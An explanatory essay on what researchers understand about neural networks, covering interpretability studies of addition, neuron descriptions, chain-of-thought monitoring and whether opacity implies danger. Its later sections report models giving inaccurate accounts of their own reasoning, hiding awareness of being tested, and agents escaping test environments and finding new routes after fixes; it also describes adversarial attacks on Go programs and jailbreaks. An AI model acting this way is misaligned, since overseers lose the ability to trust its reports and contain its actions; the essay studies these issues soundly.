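Zakai wrote his post as a reply to Guest and colleagues. He accepts that people understand neural networks at Marr's top and bottom levels, and that this is an important kind of understanding. He objects that Guest and colleagues leave out the middle level. Developers give a chess network examples of what they want without specifying whether it should memorise positions or calculate moves, or how deeply it should calculate. They have to investigate the network afterwards to find out what it does.

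He also rejects the argument from one neuron to many, because a group of neurons can do things that a single neuron can't. For example, suppose a neuron like the one in the first section, which outputs zero whenever its total is negative, has one input, the number of tablets in a dose of medicine. It should output 1 for the correct dose of two tablets, and 0 for one tablet or for three or more. No choice of weight and bias will achieve this, because as the dose goes up, the neuron's output can rise, fall or stay the same, but it can't rise and then fall.

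Four neurons can do it. The first three receive the dose and have biases of −1, −2 and −3, so they output how many tablets the dose is above one, two and three. The fourth neuron takes the first output, subtracts twice the second, and adds the third.

| Tablets | Above one | Above two | Above three | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
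| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |

Each of these neurons is as simple as the one that failed. The ability to pick out a middle value comes from the way they fit together, and someone who studied them one at a time would miss it. Guest and colleagues could fairly answer that this network is easy to understand too, but a person designed it and it has only four neurons. Nobody could follow a flow chart with six million boxes, even if the text in every box were plain English.

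### "Can in principle" and "does in practice"

On a graph, the output of those four neurons is a small triangular bump, centred on two tablets. More neurons can make more bumps, so a person can copy a curve by lining up overlapping bumps along it, each as tall as the curve is at that point. Narrower bumps give a closer copy.

This is the idea behind universal approximation. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network, with just one layer of neurons between input and output, can match any continuous function (one without sudden jumps) over a limited range, to any desired accuracy. Zakai adds a related result, that a large enough network running in a loop and reading its own earlier output can carry out any algorithm that a computer can. He concludes that networks aren't restricted to correlations, because nothing in their mathematics restricts them.

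These proofs show only what is possible. An actual network may be too small. If a network with one input needs ten bumps, a network with two needs a hundred, and one that takes in the 64 squares of a chessboard would need more bumps than there are atoms in the Earth. Cleverer arrangements need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given network has enough. It also shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might never find them. Nobody can tell from the theorem what a particular network has learned.

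Knowing the training data isn't enough to predict what a model will do either. A network trained only on doses of one, two and three tablets could get all three right and still recommend ten in another case.

Universal approximation is also limited as a reply to Guest and colleagues because it concerns which outputs a network can produce, not how it produces them. A network made of bumps is in effect a big table of answers with some smoothing in between, so the theorem is compatible with their view that networks just store data. Zakai admits that it is an open question whether training uses all the algorithms possible in theory. He reasonably takes this as further evidence that people don't understand neural networks, but it also means that only experiments on trained networks, not the mathematics, can show what networks do.

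The experiments on Leela count against Guest and colleagues' claim that networks only provide correlations, if "correlations" means direct associations between a position and a move. The network represents moves further ahead in the game and uses them to choose the next one. If "correlations" instead includes anything learned from data, such as statistics about games, the experiments don't contradict the claim, but the claim doesn't rule anything out.

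Zakai also thinks the argument about data leads back to algorithms. A chess network has to evaluate positions that were never in its training data, so it can't just look up the answer. It must have compressed the data in a way that also covers new positions, and there are many ways to do that. For example, a network that only counts pieces compresses all positions with the same pieces into one number, wherever those pieces stand. Two networks trained on the same games can compress them differently and so play differently. Asking how a network compressed the games therefore means asking which algorithm it learned.

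### A weakness in Go programs

Zakai's strongest practical reason for caring about the middle level is that different algorithms have different weaknesses. His examples are partly hypothetical, but the board game Go provides a real one.

KataGo plays Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. That program found an attack that makes KataGo lose a large ring-shaped group of stones, and the attack worked even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers, a good Go player, then learned the attack and beat several superhuman Go programs without help from a computer.

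KataGo's developer knew the program's purpose and had its code, but neither gave any hint of this weakness. The developer later added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, but researchers found new versions that still worked. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), one of them beat the retrained KataGo in 56% of games at a high search setting, using positions that a human player could easily handle. The developer couldn't look for a faulty line of code, because no person had written the faulty procedure.

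But Wang and colleagues found the weakness by playing against KataGo a great many times, not by working out its algorithm. Developers who don't understand a network can still learn a lot about where it fails, as long as they test it hard enough and in the right places.

### Whether there is a middle level to find

Zakai assumes there is an algorithm in the middle that people could describe if they worked at it. Some researchers doubt this, though they agree with him that nobody understands trained networks.

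Lillicrap and Kording think that people understand something only if they can describe it compactly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go, though people have been writing instruction books for it for a long time. They suspect that Go is too complicated to have one, and that the everyday world is even more complicated. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. These facts don't follow from any principle, so a network that knows them has to store them.

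Optimists often point out that nobody can track every molecule in a room, but physicists can describe the air very well with a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Zakai makes a similar point with billiard balls. Lillicrap and Kording, writing mainly about brains, argue that this works for a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and the effects of past events on them soon disappear. Brain cells, they say, may each be different, with a memory that goes back to birth. A trained network resembles the brain in this respect, since each of its parameters ended up with its own value for its own reasons.

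Gyges goes further and predicts that more advanced systems will be harder to explain, and that some will be impossible to explain. If a network wastes nothing, the only correct explanation of what it does may be the entire network. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly argues that complex systems don't easily reduce to simple mechanisms.

On the other side, an essay on Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, points out that an operating system in the form a machine runs is also an enormous list of numbers, and that people can often make sense of such programs eventually. The comparison is encouraging but a little too favourable, because people wrote the operating system in pieces that made sense to them, so an explanation of manageable size existed before anyone looked for it. A neural network isn't guaranteed to have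 such an explanation. The look-ahead in Leela is better evidence because researchers were able to describe it even though no one designed it. Their description did get messier as they learned more.

Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding test of understanding. If people had a good language for describing what trained networks do, they could use it to write a powerful network without training one. Nobody has written a capable language model that way.

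### Which disagreements are about words

Guest and colleagues use "mechanism" for the parts of a network and how they connect, while interpretability researchers use "mechanistic" for the algorithm those parts carry out. Both sides can therefore be right when one says that people know the mechanism and the other says they don't.

Even if two experts both cite Marr's levels and agree on the facts about a network, they could give opposite answers about whether people understand it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some earlier work on machine learning put the training procedure at the algorithmic level. Researchers who use the term that way know the algorithm, because people wrote it. Zakai instead uses that level for the algorithm the network learned, which nobody wrote.

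Critics of the claim that nobody understands these models sometimes concede its main point in passing. Cybernetic Forests' *The Black Box Myth* says that people know why language models write what they do, since "it's the data", but adds that nobody knows the precise mechanism. Most researchers who make the claim would accept both statements.

Guest and colleagues are right that "understanding" has no technical definition here, but this weakens their own position as much as anyone's. If the word is too vague for "nobody understands neural networks" to be a scientific finding, the same is true of "experts understand neural networks". It would help if both sides replaced the word with whichever of the five meanings they intended. They would probably readily agree that the builders know how they made the network and what they trained it to do, and that nobody can predict everything it will do.

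They would still disagree about whether trained networks do anything more interesting than store and retrieve data. That is a factual question, and the evidence from chess favours Zakai, at least for that network. Nobody knows whether people will ever be able to describe a large language model's algorithm in a form they can follow, but that is a factual question too.

The comparison with pendulums is partly factual too. A double pendulum is hard to predict because nobody can measure its starting position perfectly, and tiny errors grow quickly. Language models and databases don't have this problem, since anyone with access can read their contents exactly. But when a database returns something odd, a programmer can trace the result through a search procedure that a person wrote. A language model has no such procedure to consult. Pendulums and databases show that experts can understand a system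 and still be surprised by it, but they don't show that experts understand language models.

Zakai suspects that the disagreement is really about what people conclude from the claim. Some enthusiasts reason that these networks might be conscious because nobody knows how they work. He agrees with Guest and colleagues that this doesn't follow, but he thinks they should have attacked the inference instead of the premise, which can be true even if the conclusion isn't justified.

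## How much of a model researchers can explain

Developers know how they trained a model and what they trained it to do, so the claim that nobody understands how it works depends on how much of the learned algorithm researchers have recovered and how often they can explain a particular output. Addition is a good test because a sum has one right answer and most people know a method for finding it. Researchers can therefore check whether a model uses the same method.

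When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, to add 36 and 59, it answers 95 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers two unsurprising explanations. The model might have memorised a huge table of sums, or it might use the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

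*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once. One path estimates the total. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for totals near 92. The other path works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

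The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced how it had computed the 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before, so its description was wrong. They think the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but had to find its own way of doing it.

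The last-digit feature also turned up in places that don't look like arithmetic. When the model fills in the year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, it uses the feature for 6 plus 9, apparently because it is adding 36 to 1959. The researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the model's prediction changed to 1998. A feature's label is only a guess about what the feature does, but here changing the feature had the effect that the guess implied. Lindsey and colleagues still don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

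### Numbers on a helix

A month earlier, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) had studied three openly available models with six to eight billion parameters each. The researchers gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best model, Llama 3.1-8B, got 98% right, and the other two got about 80%.

In all three models, the activations for the numbers form a helix. The position along its length gives the size of the number. The helix winds at four rates at once, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so the position around it gives the number's remainder after division by each of these. Each rate works like a clock dial. On the dial with ten positions, 36 goes around three times and stops at 6, and 59 stops at 9. To add them, the model starts at 6 and moves on 9 places to 5, the last digit of 95.

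| Positions on the dial | 36 | 59 | Their sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, so the total is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0, so it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5, so it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The largest dial gives the answer by itself, but its positions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a slight error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The dial with two positions helps rule out those mistakes, because 94 and 96 are both half a turn from 95 on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use dials because activations are too noisy for models to add accurately by size alone.

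To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced its activations with the ones their formula gives for the original number. If the original sum was 36 + 59, this should raise the model's score for 95. In GPT-J, the model they studied most closely, the score rose about 86% as much as it did with the real activations for the original number. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no such effect.

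Checks like the scrambled helix matter because researchers can easily find structure that isn't there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the field's main methods can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people.

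Kantamneni and Tegmark's explanation of addition is quite detailed. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, and 20 of them move most of the information that matters for addition. With 1% of its neurons working normally and the rest held at their average values, the model still got 80% of the sums right. But the researchers couldn't find out how those neurons perform the addition itself, the step that turns the helices for 36 and 59 into the helix for 95. They suspect that the model uses a formula from school trigonometry, cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they were unable to isolate that calculation.

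The helix also seems to matter less in Llama, the model best at adding, and it doesn't fully account for how GPT-J handles some other tasks, such as division. Kantamneni and Tegmark think the dials may be one of several methods a model uses together. That would fit the study of Claude, where one path also dealt with last digits and another with size.

### How researchers extract features

Lindsey and colleagues could trace those paths only because they had first broken the model's activations down into features. Many researchers believe this step is necessary because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts.

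Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is active when the text is about dogs, the second when it is about France, and both when it is about tax. Someone who sees that both neurons are active can't tell whether the text is about dogs in France or about tax.

To separate such mixtures, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to copy what the model's layers of neurons produce. It has its own set of features, and its training adds up two penalties:

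total penalty = copying error + λ × penalty for active features

The researchers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty for using many features at once. In the toy example, the second network could have one feature each for dogs, France and tax. When both neurons are active, it can reproduce their activity exactly with either the tax feature alone or the dogs and France features together. The penalty is smaller for one feature than for two, so the network uses the tax feature. This is usually right, because people write about tax more often than about French dogs, but it is wrong when the text is about French dogs.

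The features come out of training unlabeled, so a researcher reads the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label that fits them.

Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The gap between these numbers shows that a great deal is missing, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much. Taken at face value, the numbers mean that researchers have found about 3% of those concepts, or less. But researchers decide how many features the second network may have before they train it, so the first number is partly their choice. Ameisen and colleagues trained versions for Claude 3.5 Haiku with as few as 300,000 features and as many as 30 million. A larger set can also split one concept into several finer ones,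 and Lindsey and colleagues admit that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a free collection of such networks for its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so other researchers no longer have to train their own. The collection weakens the claim only indirectly, by letting many more people look for explanations. It doesn't measure what share of those models anyone understands.

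### One prompt in four

A list of features isn't an algorithm, so researchers also need to know how the features affect each other. Ameisen and colleagues do this for one prompt at a time:

1. They run the prompt and record which features are active, typically about a hundred for each token.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one and to the answer.
3. They draw the result as a graph and delete the weakest contributions.
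4. They change some of the features in the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

Each stage loses something. When the researchers replaced the neurons in a small 18-layer test model with extracted features, the result chose the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that left out easy cases. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add correction terms that make up the difference exactly, but nobody can interpret those terms. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model, so the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. Deleting the weak contributions removes about nine-tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. The remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, which the researchers group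 by hand into a diagram small enough to read.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, they write, their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. The published examples are therefore short texts on which the method succeeded.

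The successes are still impressive. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates features for Texas and combines them with features for capitals to get Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became Sacramento. They also had some success explaining how the model writes poetry, which Gyges saw no way to do from its matrices. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", the model had features active for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit" instead. They had expected to show that the model didn't plan ahead. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their features missed the words it had planned.

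These results refute the strong version of the claim, but not Amodei's weaker one. When VandeHei and Allen wrote in 2025 that the companies "don't know why their machines do what they do", Anthropic had already explained a good part of why one of its machines answered "Austin". But Amodei's example was a summary of a financial document, which might contain thousands of words, and nobody has traced how a model produces anything like that.

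The two companies behind much of this work have since changed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving particular safety problems. Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main goal had been to understand models' mechanisms fully, but that it now concentrates on research likely to help within 18 months. Lindsey's stated reasons are mostly about how urgent the safety problems have become, and don't amount to an admission that the old goal was impossible. These changes make a full explanation from either team less likely in the near future.

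### 9.9 and 9.11

In 2024 many language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. *Monitor* (2024), from the AI research lab Transluce, investigates this mistake in Llama 3.1-8B. Transluce's tool finds the neurons that contributed most to an answer and groups them by descriptions of what usually activates them.

Some of the neurons behind the wrong answer were related to dates, including the September 11 attacks, and others to Bible verses. If 9.9 and 9.11 are read as dates or as chapter and verse, 9.11 comes later. When the researchers suppressed these neurons, the model gave the right answer.

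This is the kind of explanation that Amodei says is missing when a model makes a mistake where it is usually accurate. It is incomplete, because suppressing some neurons can fix an answer even if they weren't the only cause of the error. But it is more useful than saying that models are bad at arithmetic. A developer can learn from it that the model was treating the numbers as labels for things in a sequence, and can look for the same confusion elsewhere, such as in software version numbers.

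### Readable neurons

Transluce used the model's own neurons for this, although most of the field had given up on them. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 Anthropic rated how understandable each neuron in a very small language model was, on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0. In a project the same year, OpenAI could make sense of about 1.7% of the neurons it looked at.

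Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that this had been a mistake. He writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that what looks like an arbitrary mixture of concepts is usually one concept that grew. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

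Cammarata, who knows the subject very well, estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These rough figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations the auditor considers.

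A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea more strictly on another Qwen model. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, almost any random passage is obviously wrong. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

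Anthropic published its own study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), in November 2026. It looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1-8B fires on text about two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

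They read the neurons' contributions with the Jacobian lens, which translates what is happening in the middle of a model into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise corrupts some of its readings, and they have built a better version. The 1% could change, but it would have to be wrong by a large factor for neurons to look like the jumble that researchers saw in 2023.

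This work weakens the claim that nobody understands how these models work. When Yudkowsky wrote about "giant inscrutable matrices" in 2022, few people could say what any given number in them was for. Now researchers can give a short and fairly accurate description of most neurons in some models, and Shone and Dunlap have begun to use these descriptions to look for hidden behaviour.

But to describe the algorithm, researchers also have to explain how the neurons work together. The four neurons that picked out a dose of two tablets were each easy to describe, and the useful part was how they fitted together. Researchers can sometimes identify a small group of neurons that does a particular job. About 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a simple grammar task, according to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), though writing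 a whole sentence well takes many more.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons 23 models needed if their error was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had found the same rise when they zeroed the weakest 92% of the activations in the specialised parts of their model. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, and the largest about 286,000. At one description per second, reading about every neuron the largest model needed for a single token would take more than three days without a break.

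The post had attracted almost no attention by early December, and Goodfire hadn't replied to it there. Its count of 286,000 neurons doesn't contradict Cammarata, because each neuron could have one clear function. But if the post is right, explanations in terms of neurons get longer as models improve, and people will need some way to summarise them.

### Predicting the average

Researchers also know things about models that they found without looking inside. The best-known example is how error falls as models get bigger. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's average error at predicting the next token follows a smooth curve, as long as it has enough training data:

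error is proportional to (number of parameters)^−0.076

Under the formula, making a model ten times larger multiplies its error by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a 16% reduction. Another tenfold increase brings the error to about 70% of its original value. OpenAI used the same kind of regularity to forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

Anyone who says that AI development is pure guesswork is ignoring this knowledge. Tigges and colleagues describe the 2.9% rise in error in Goodfire's result as modest, but according to the formula, removing almost a third of a model's parameters would raise error by about as much. The comparison is rough, since Kaplan and colleagues studied older and much smaller models, but it suggests that the weak activations matter more than the percentage implies.

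But the average can hide large changes in a particular skill. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a model learns to add perfectly, so its error on those tokens falls from 5 to 0. Its average error over all tokens falls by only 0.0005. If the average was 2, the change would be too small to notice on a graph. The curve also wouldn't show that the model adds with clock dials.

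### What a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is much easier than tracing features. It is also better evidence of how a model reached its answer than Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59, which Claude gave after answering. Each token a model produces depends on the ones before it, so reasoning written before the answer can be part of how the model reaches that answer.

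Whether a model's written reasoning is part of the computation that produces its answer varies from case to case. Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the square root of 0.64, and the model wrote that it was working from the square root of 64. The researchers found features inside the model for that step. When they gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done the calculation, but they could find no sign of one. When they supplied a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling these cases apart.

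Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, one agent wrote that what they were doing was outside the intended scope. But researchers increasingly doubt that models will keep writing such things down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in the first phase of training. If that continues, the problem will get worse as developers build better models, even if nobody trains a model to hide anything.

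Lindsey gives examples from both companies. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who can only read what a model writes may therefore understand the reasoning of new models less well than that of old ones.

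People with access to a model's activations can instead train a model to describe them in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information.

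When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without mentioning it, even in its written reasoning. But the training rewards a description only for helping the second copy rebuild the numbers, so a description can read well and still be wrong. The researchers used other methods to check the descriptions.

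## Does danger follow from not understanding?

Researchers can explain parts of what a model does, but nobody can explain the whole learned algorithm of any large language model. People who say so in public usually want their listeners to conclude that the models are dangerous. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. The builders cannot explain the algorithm that a model has learned.
2. Without that explanation, they cannot rule out that the model will do something harmful.
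3. The models are powerful enough for harmful behaviour to matter.
4. Therefore, building or releasing them is dangerous.

Amodei covers the first two steps in one sentence of his 2025 essay. He writes that because developers don't understand a model's mechanisms, they can't "meaningfully predict" harmful actions they never intended, and so they "struggle to rule them out".

The first premise is true of the whole algorithm. The third is harder to dispute now that companies let models operate computers than it was in 2023, when chatbots mostly wrote text for people to read. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that nobody can rule out harm without an explanation, which is false as a general rule. A model running on a computer with no connection to anything else can't break into another company's servers, whatever algorithm it has learned. The premise holds only where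 barriers and tests fall short, so the strength of the argument depends on how good they are.

"Rule out" is also too strict. Nobody can rule out that a particular airliner will crash, but people board it because they know crashes are extremely rare. A developer would likewise have to show that a harm is rare enough, given how bad it would be.

### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 tasks, picked at random from the kinds of things people will use it for, and it does nothing harmful in any of them. The developer wants to know how high the model's failure rate could still be.

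If the model fails on a share *p* of all tasks, it passes any one test with probability 1 − *p*. It passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer can look for the failure rate at which a clean run would be so lucky that it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

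*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean run. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 30,000 times a day.

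| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in 100 million daily uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The true number of failures could also be zero, and the developer can't tell from the tests. How much this matters depends on the harm. A company could survive 30,000 rude replies a day, but 30,000 break-ins a day would be a catastrophe. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would have to run 300 million tests, as many tasks as users give the model in three days, check every result, and find no failures.

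### When the limit doesn't hold

The calculation assumes that real use looks like the tests. Suppose one use in a thousand is a kind the tests left out, and the model fails on half of those. It would then fail 50,000 times a day, well above the supposed maximum, and the developer could run the same kind of test for years without discovering these failures.

Small differences in setting can matter a great deal. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how readily a model breaks into surrounding computer systems during a hacking exercise. When OpenAI ran the model with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the rate of break-ins could fall to less than a hundredth of the rate in the research setup. The product was safer than the test in this case, but if the difference were equally large in the other direction, a limit of 3 in 10,000 from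 the tests could mean 3 in 100 in real use, or three million failures a day.

Some users also look for failures. People keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into doing what its developer has forbidden, and Amodei writes that the only way to discover one is by trying. Testing a model on a random sample of ordinary requests is a poor way to predict what these users will get it to do. KataGo could have won any number of ordinary games of Go without anyone learning that it loses large ring-shaped groups of stones.

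The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will pass all *n* of them, however large *n* is. Anthropic had some reason to worry about this with Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Amodei compares testing for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers can be informative but nobody would rely on them.

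Machines can behave differently in tests without having anything like a mind. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed this. University researchers noticed the problem without reading the software, by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise make their tests resemble real use, but this becomes harder as models get better at spotting the differences. Evan Hubinger, who leads this kind of testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that it was "starting to get really hard", according to VandeHei and Allen.

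An explanation of the algorithm would help because it also covers cases that nobody has tried. Someone who knows how far ahead a chess program looks can tell, without playing a game, which traps it will fall into. But the explanation would have to be nearly complete, since knowing that Leela's network looks ahead wasn't enough to predict its moves. The partial explanations that exist for language models can reveal particular problems but are far from ruling any out.

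### Ether, lithium, storms and strangers

People already live with many things they can't explain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, and scientists still argue about how these drugs make a patient unconscious. Psychiatrists have given lithium to people with mania since 1949, and how it works is still unclear. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month. Nobody can read anyone else's mind, as Pichai and Altman both pointed out when interviewers pressed them about AI.

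These cases show that not understanding something doesn't by itself make it too dangerous to use. Amodei lists both snowflakes and economies among the things people understand in principle but not in detail. Snowflakes are harmless and economies sometimes ruin millions of people, so the lack of detailed understanding can't explain why one is more dangerous than the other. But in each of the familiar cases, something else makes up for the missing explanation, and an AI company may not have it.

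Doctors rely on long experience to use anaesthetics safely. Ether has not changed since 1846, so every operation using it has added to the same record of its effects. AI companies replace their models every few months, and nobody can assume that an old model's record applies to its replacement, even if the two are similar. Some patients also died while doctors were gaining their experience. In 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died within minutes of breathing chloroform before having a toenail removed. Society can learn about a danger this way if each accident harms one patient, but not if the first accident is very large.

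Lithium is a better comparison for people who favour releasing AI models. The dose that helps is close to the dose that poisons, and the drug killed some early patients. Doctors made it much safer by measuring its level in patients' blood, which they could do without knowing how the drug works. An AI company might find a measurement that warns of harmful behaviour. But doctors know which level is dangerous because they have seen what happens to patients above it, and AI companies have far less evidence to draw on.

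Modern drugs also go through clinical trials, where the rule of three applies as much as it does to AI. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the drug could still cause it in one patient in a thousand. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after they approve a drug. Drug testers have the advantage that a drug can't detect that it is in a trial. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot's everyday mistakes, such as bad medical advice, because they harm people separately and users can report them, but it works badly for a model that might behave well until it has an unusual opportunity.

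The weather is a weaker comparison. Meteorologists know the physics and are limited mostly by small measurement errors, as with the double pendulum. They also know how reliable their forecasts are, because they can check them every day. Weather is unavoidable, whereas a company chooses whether to release a model. Weather also doesn't adapt to the defenses people build against it, as AI agents can. In early July 2026, OpenAI closed several routes its agents had been using to get out of their test environment. When it resumed the tests, agents found a new route within about a day.

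The closest comparison is with other people's minds, which we also rely on without fully understanding them. A hospital hires surgeons based on their training, references and record of past operations, without examining their brains. It can do this partly because human beings are fairly similar and have thousands of years of experience with each other. One person can also do only so much damage before somebody notices, and where one person could do a lot, institutions add checks, such as the second signature banks often require for large payments. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies can share what they discover, so the usual limit on one person's power doesn't apply. The comparison is therefore a reasonable argument for using models under supervision, but a poor one for using them without it.

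### Opacity hides danger as well as safety

Nobody can show that something bad is happening inside a model if they can't see inside it, as supporters of the claim admit. Amodei writes that opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence of the risks he worries about, and so hard to persuade people to act on them. As of April 2025, he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by AI in real-world conditions, because researchers couldn't catch a model "red-handed" having such thoughts. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he could sympathise with both reactions.

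The first premise supports the conclusion that nobody knows how dangerous the models are, not that they are dangerous. This is a serious objection to treating ignorance as evidence of danger.

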